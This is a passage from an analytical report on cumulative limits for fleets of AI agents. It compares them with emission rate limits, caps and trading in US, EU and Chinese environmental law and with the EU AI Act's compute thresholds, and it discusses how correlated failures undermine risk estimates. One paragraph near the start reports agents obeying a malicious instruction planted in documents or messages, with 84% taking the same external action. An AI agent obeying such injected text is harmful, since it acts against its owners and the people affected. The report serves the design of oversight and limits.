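Models from different developers also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including many of the strongest of mid-2026, on the same mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them.

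Copies in a fleet usually work on different tasks, so they share fewer failures unless something reaches them all at once. Mohammadi looked for such events in public test records where agents with different tasks encountered the same malicious instruction, planted in a document or message. On average, 84% of the agents that encountered a given instruction took the same external action.

### What shared failures do to the estimates

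Suppose each of 10,000 copies fails with probability 0.001, so the expected number of failures is 10. If the copies fail independently, the chance of more than 30 failures is less than one in ten million. If they all fail together or not at all, the expected number is still 10, but the chance of more than 30 failures is one in 1,000, and in that case all 10,000 copies fail.

Even a weak dependence matters in a large fleet. If any two copies' failures have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the number of failures is

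$$N p (1-p)\,\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big).$$

With $\rho = 0.01$, the last factor is about 101, so the typical deviation from 10 failures grows from about 3 to about 32. Because of the same factor, a fleet's record of 10,000 such runs gives only as much evidence about the failure rate as about 99 independent runs.

The correlation between pairs of copies does not determine how often many copies fail together. Suppose three copies each fail half the time, and any two of them are independent. If the third fails exactly when the other two both fail or both succeed, all three fail together a quarter of the time. If the third fails exactly when only one of the other two fails, the three never all fail together. In real data, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations among Chen's 67 models predicted that all of them would fail on about 2% of the problems, less than half the actual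 rate.

The union bound still holds, but over thousands of copies it usually exceeds 1. Bhardwaj and colleagues get a better bound by measuring how often groups of agents succeed together and then finding the worst joint distribution that fits the measurements. In a test with four agents, all four succeeded on 53% of tasks. The method's lower bound was 25% using data on single agents and pairs, and 41% when it also used data on triples. Fitting a convenient model of the dependence instead can give misleading bounds. In their simulation of a wrong model that matched every pair, a nominal 95% bound was correct 36% of the time with 250 tasks but only 1% with 2,000, because the additional data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

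Shared failures can also undermine a ledger that charges estimated losses. Mohammadi's ledger assumes that the owner can recover 75% of an order's value on average. When the event that set off the rush also cut recovery to 25%, the true loss exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs while the ledger still showed the fleet within its limit. Raising the charges during the rush helped only if the system noticed the change almost at once, and a delay of ten time units eliminated the benefit. A ledger that counts changed settings doesn't need to estimate losses, so it stops the fleet at 50 changes even if every copy makes the same mistake.

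## Caps and rate limits in environmental law

Thousands of power plants can each obey a limit on emissions per unit of electricity while their combined emissions grow. The same can happen with the combined effects of thousands of copies of an AI agent that each stay within their own limits. Environmental law has dealt with this problem for decades and uses four kinds of limit. Let $e_t$ be the emissions and $x_t$ the output in period $t$, and let $\rho$ be the permitted emissions per unit of output.

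| Legal instrument | Condition | Formal property |
|---|---|---|
| Emission rate limit | $e_t \le \rho x_t$ at each source, for every $t$ | per-step rule |
| Intensity target | $\sum e_t \le \rho \sum x_t$ over several periods | limit on a ratio of two sums |
| Absolute cap | $\sum e_t \le B$ over a year | budget |
| Ambient standard | average concentration at a place, over a fixed time such as 24 hours, stays below a level | window average |

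In the first two conditions, output appears on the right-hand side, so the permitted total rises with output. Suppose a coal plant generates 10 million megawatt-hours a year and emits 0.5 kilograms of sulfur dioxide (SO₂) per megawatt-hour, the most its rate limit allows. It emits 5,000 tonnes a year. If it doubles its output, it emits 10,000 tonnes and still obeys the limit. Under a cap of 5,000 tonnes a year, it would have to halve its rate to 0.25 kilograms per megawatt-hour to double its output. If the law lets plants trade their permits (called allowances), it could instead buy allowances for 5,000 tonnes from other plants. Those plants would then have to emit 5,000 tonnes less, so the total across all plants would stay the same.

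American coal plants came close to this example in 2025. Their generation grew 13% and their emissions of smog-forming nitrogen oxides (NOx) grew 12%, so emissions per megawatt-hour hardly changed. *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* (Reilly, 2026) reports that NOx from the Hunter plant in Utah rose 78%, from about 4,500 tons to more than 8,000. The owner attributed the rise to higher output and said the plant complied with all its limits.

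### Pollutants that accumulate

If a fraction $\lambda$ of a pollutant remains from one period to the next, its level under constant emissions $e$ settles at $e/(1-\lambda)$. SO₂ leaves the air within days, so its level drops soon after emissions do, and a rate limit works fairly well while output is steady. Carbon dioxide (CO₂) behaves more as if $\lambda$ were 1. Much of it stays in the air for centuries, and warming depends roughly on the total people have emitted. Constant emissions therefore keep adding to warming, and only a limit on the total can stop it.

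The remaining carbon budget is the amount of CO₂ that the world can still emit before warming reaches a given level. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts it at 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, about three and a half years of emissions at the 2026 rate of 43.3 billion tonnes. If the world cut emissions by the same percentage every year, starting in 2027, it would need cuts of about 22% a year to stay within the budget. Indicators of Global Climate Change estimated 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, which leaves only about 90 billion after that year's emissions. So $B$ is uncertain by more than a year of emissions even for the best-known budget in environmental policy.

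### Caps in the United States and Europe

The US Acid Rain Program, which began in 1995, caps power plants' total SO₂ emissions but limits only the rate of their NOx emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Progress Report* (2022) describes the rules. The SO₂ cap has been 8.95 million tons a year since 2010, about half of what the sector emitted in 1980, and plants can trade allowances. The NOx limits apply to certain coal boilers and are set in pounds per unit of heat. A company may average the rates of several boilers, as long as their combined emissions do not exceed what they would have been at the individual limits.

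By 2022, annual SO₂ emissions had fallen 93% from their 1995 level, to 852,000 tons, and NOx emissions had fallen 87%, according to EPA's *Power Sector Programs Progress Report Fact Sheet* (2024). Other programmes capped NOx in many states, and plants also switched from coal to gas for economic reasons, so the similar declines don't show that rate limits work almost as well as caps.

The national SO₂ cap is now too loose to limit emissions. Coal plants' SO₂ emissions rose 18% in 2025, from 597,000 to 705,000 tons, but were still only 8% of the cap. Regional caps in the eastern states are tighter. A fixed budget stops constraining behavior once usage falls far below it.

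The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) avoids this by lowering its cap every year. It covers about 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions, including those from power stations, factories and flights. Emissions in the covered sectors have halved since the system started in 2005. The annual reduction is a percentage of a fixed starting amount, so the cap falls in a straight line and can reach zero. Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*, reports that the reduction was 1.7% a year until 2020 and is now 4.3%, rising to 4.4% from 2028. At that pace the cap would reach zero in 2039.

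In July 2026 the European Commission proposed slowing the reduction to 3.7% a year from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036, so that new allowances would still enter the system in the 2040s. The environmental group WWF estimates that this would permit 2 billion more tonnes of emissions, almost two years' worth at the system's current rate. Member states and the European Parliament must agree to the proposal, and the governments aimed for a deal by early 2027. The Commission calls the old path unrealistic, and Italy had wanted to suspend the system. A verifier can prove that a total stays within $B$, but the people who set $B$ can raise it when staying within it becomes expensive.

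The proposal would also let companies emit more in exchange for permanent removals of CO₂ from the air. That turns the cap into an energy objective, in which gains offset losses. Here the offset is legitimate if the removal is permanent, so the Commission excludes tree planting.

### A total for each river

The US Clean Water Act limits the total amount of a pollutant entering a body of water where limits on each source have failed. States must keep a list, updated every two years, of waters that do not meet quality standards even though polluters meet the technology-based limits. For each pollutant in each of these waters, the state calculates a total maximum daily load (TMDL), the largest amount that the water can take and still meet the standard. As EPA's *Overview of Identifying and Restoring Impaired Waters under Section 303(d)* explains, the state divides this amount among the sources,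 much as an owner can split a budget among copies of an agent.

This cap has an advantage over most because $B$ is based on the condition of the river instead of a political bargain. But it is harder to enforce because runoff from farmland usually needs no discharge permit, while factories and sewage plants need permits that can include their share. The rule also had little effect until lawsuits forced the states and the EPA to act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*.

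### China's move from intensity to caps

China's national carbon market is the world's largest. In 2026 it covers 3,680 companies with about 8.3 billion tonnes of CO₂, more than 65% of the national total, according to Xinhua's *China's carbon market expands as annual trading volume hits record high* (2026). But it has no fixed cap. ICAP's *China National ETS*, a profile by the International Carbon Action Partnership, explains that the "cap" is the sum of what companies receive, which the authorities adjust to actual production. It rose from about 4.5 billion tonnes in 2020 to 5.2 billion in 2023, when the market still covered only power plants. (The rules on which plants to include also changed slightly.)

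Under the 2025 formula for steel, cement and aluminium, for example, a plant whose emissions per unit of output are 10% higher than the sector's reference value receives allowances for 98.5% of its emissions. If it emits 1 million tonnes, it has to buy 15,000 allowances. If it doubles production, it emits another million tonnes and has to buy only 15,000 more.

China's economy-wide target has the same form. The five-year plan for 2026–2030 requires a 17% cut in CO₂ per unit of GDP and sets no absolute cap. Emissions will then fall only if the economy grows by less than about 3.8% a year. At 5%, the growth rate in 2025, they could rise by 6% over the five years. Patel (2026), in *Q&A*, quotes an estimate by the analyst Lauri Myllyvirta that the target would allow emissions to rise by 3–6%. Climate Action Tracker's *REACTION* also criticizes the target for allowing a rise and calls for absolute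 targets.

China has announced absolute caps but has not yet applied them. Gas Processing News' *China's carbon market to introduce absolute emissions caps from 2027* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the government announced caps by 2027 for industries with fairly stable emissions, and by 2030 for the whole market. Industries with stable emissions are the easiest place to start, but they are also where a cap differs least from a rate limit. According to LexisNexis' *MEE Releases Allowance Allocation Plan for National Carbon Market*, the allocation for 2026 still depends on intensity. The national climate plan that Liu (2026) describes in *Q&A* repeats the 17% target and adds a 3% cut per unit of product in the industries under the carbon market.

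### Where caps leak

A cap limits only the emissions it covers. If a European steel mill closes and a foreign one makes the same steel, emissions under the EU cap fall while the world's emissions may not. Economists call this carbon leakage. To discourage it, the EU gives companies 43% of allowances for free, and in 2026 it began to phase in a carbon charge on some imports. Free allowances were due to end in 2034, but the July proposal would extend them to 2038. Global figures also depend on which emissions are counted. The Global Carbon Project expects fossil CO₂ emissions to fall 0.4% in 2026 but total emissions to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, because deforestation and peat fires count only in the total.

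A cap also doesn't limit emissions at any one place. If two towns each have a plant that emits 50 tonnes, and one plant buys all the other's allowances and uses them, the total is still 100 tonnes but one town gets all of it. The Labadie plant in Missouri emitted 38,300 tons of SO₂ in 2025, the most of any US coal plant and about 5% of the sector's total, while the sector was far below the national cap. Its owner says the plant meets all requirements. Ambient standards exist for this reason, and they apply to the air at each place, whatever the source of the pollution.

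Most trading systems let companies save unused allowances for later years, which is called banking. Emissions in one year can then exceed that year's cap, but total emissions over all years cannot exceed the sum of the yearly caps. This does little harm for CO₂, because warming depends mainly on total emissions. For a pollutant that harms people's lungs on the day they breathe it, a burst is worse than the same amount spread over years.

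The EU's surplus of saved allowances was 1,023,494,202 in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*. *EU ETS review impact on the market balance* (2026), by the climate think tank Sandbag, also counts allowances in official reserves and puts the surplus at 1.9 billion for 2026, or 1.7 times the year's emissions. When the surplus is too high, the EU moves part of it into a reserve, and the July proposal would halve the rate at which it does so. China limits banking directly. Since 2024, a power company can carry over at most 10,000 tonnes plus 1.5 times its net sales of allowances. This limit resembles the capped allowance for agents that save up unused changes.

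All of these limits depend on measurement. China reported that it cut its carbon intensity by 17.7% between 2021 and 2025, just short of its 18% target, but Myllyvirta had calculated 12% and attributes the difference to China's new method, which also counts emissions from industrial processes such as making cement. In Texas, reported SO₂ from the Limestone coal plant almost quadrupled in 2025, from about 4,500 to 17,000 tons. Its owner says that a monitor broke down and that the EPA's rules for filling gaps in the data overstated the plant's emissions. If so, one faulty monitor accounts for up to a ninth of the national increase. Such cautious rules are still sensible, because otherwise a company could save allowances by letting its monitor break.

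### The case for rates

Economists who favour rates point out that setting a cap requires a forecast of output. Suppose a government expects output to grow by 20% and sets a cap at today's emissions, so emissions per unit must fall by 17%. If output grows by 40%, the same cap requires a cut of 29% per unit, which may be far more expensive. If output shrinks by 10%, the cap requires no cut and leaves companies with spare allowances. A rate limit 17% below today's level requires the same cut per unit in every case. ICAP describes China's formula as a way to encourage efficiency without immediately limiting output or creating large shortages and surpluses. Rates also reduce leakage, because a company that produces more at home receives more allowances.

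The main drawback of rate limits is that companies get extra allowances for extra output. This in effect subsidizes production, so companies have little reason to cut emissions by producing less. An aluminium producer told S&P Global that a real cap would help, because cutting production would then reduce what the company owes.

Because CO₂ accumulates, a cap on its long-run total is easier to justify than a strict cap for each year. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when the cost of cutting pollution is uncertain, a fixed quantity is better than a price if damage rises steeply with emissions, and a price is better if damage rises slowly. One year of CO₂ is a small part of the total, so a moderate overshoot in one year adds little damage if later years make up for it. A budget over decades with some flexibility between years therefore suits CO₂, and banking provides part of that flexibility.

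The two kinds of limit can also be used together. The Asia Society Policy Institute (2023) recommended that China combine an intensity-based limit with an absolute cap from 2026 to 2030, with the cap starting loose and tightening over time. The rate limit is stricter while output is low, and the cap becomes stricter once output grows enough.

### Compute thresholds in AI law

The best-known cumulative quantity in AI law is the computation used to train a model. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training computation exceeds $10^{25}$ floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose a systemic risk. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which still contains this threshold. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose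 AI models* (2025) gives a lower threshold, $10^{23}$, as a criterion for whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

The threshold triggers duties instead of capping the running total. A company may exceed the threshold by any amount, but it must then test the model against attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The total includes compute used for pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, so a company can't stay under the threshold just by splitting one training run into stages.

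Companies may still be able to avoid a threshold by splitting the work among themselves. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If five companies in turn each add 30%, none of them becomes the provider, although together they add 150%. Any shared limit has this gap if each company's use is counted separately.

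The threshold also becomes outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon exceed it and that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one. The threshold can become too high as well. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that needed $10^{25}$ operations would need about $10^{24}$ two years later and fall below the threshold. The Act lets the Commission change the threshold for this reason and designate models below it.

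Two proposals from 2025 include true caps. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposed a cap of $10^{27}$ operations for training a model and a rate limit of $10^{20}$ operations per second for running one in the essay *Keep the Future Human*. The rate limit restricts how fast a system can compute, not its total computation. A system running at that limit performs $10^{27}$ operations every 116 days, and a second copy would double that. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. For agents already in use, the closest equivalents are the shared budgets and ledgers described earlier, which operators set for themselves.

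### Tonnes and harms

Carbon caps work because tonnes of CO₂ are easy to count and interchangeable. Burning a given amount of a given coal releases about the same amount of CO₂ each time, so fuel records are a good substitute for a sensor in the chimney. A tonne emitted in Poland warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted in Spain, so plants in the two countries can trade allowances.

No such constant links computation to harm. Two models trained with $10^{25}$ operations can behave very differently, and the same model can tutor a child or help with a cyberattack. A compute threshold is therefore like a limit on fuel of unknown carbon content. It is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine closely, but it does not bound the damage they cause.

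Most AI harms aren't interchangeable either. A leaked medical record and a power cut have no common unit, so someone would have to choose weights to add them up. If an operator could trade one against the other, those weights would determine how many records an agent may leak in return for preventing a power cut. SO₂ has a mild version of this problem, since a tonne emitted near a city harms more people than a tonne emitted in a desert, and the law therefore sets separate limits for each place. An AI agent could likewise have a separate cumulative limit on each thing its owner can count, such as deleted files, money spent or changed settings. This loses the efficiency of trading but keeps the counts meaningful.

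Carbon markets check compliance after the fact, usually once a year, and China can deduct the shortfall from the next allocation of a company that refuses to surrender the allowances it owes. That is acceptable for CO₂ because emitting one tonne less next year roughly makes up for emitting one tonne too many this year. An agent that has published a confidential database cannot make up for it by publishing less next year, so a limit on such harm has to block the action in advance.
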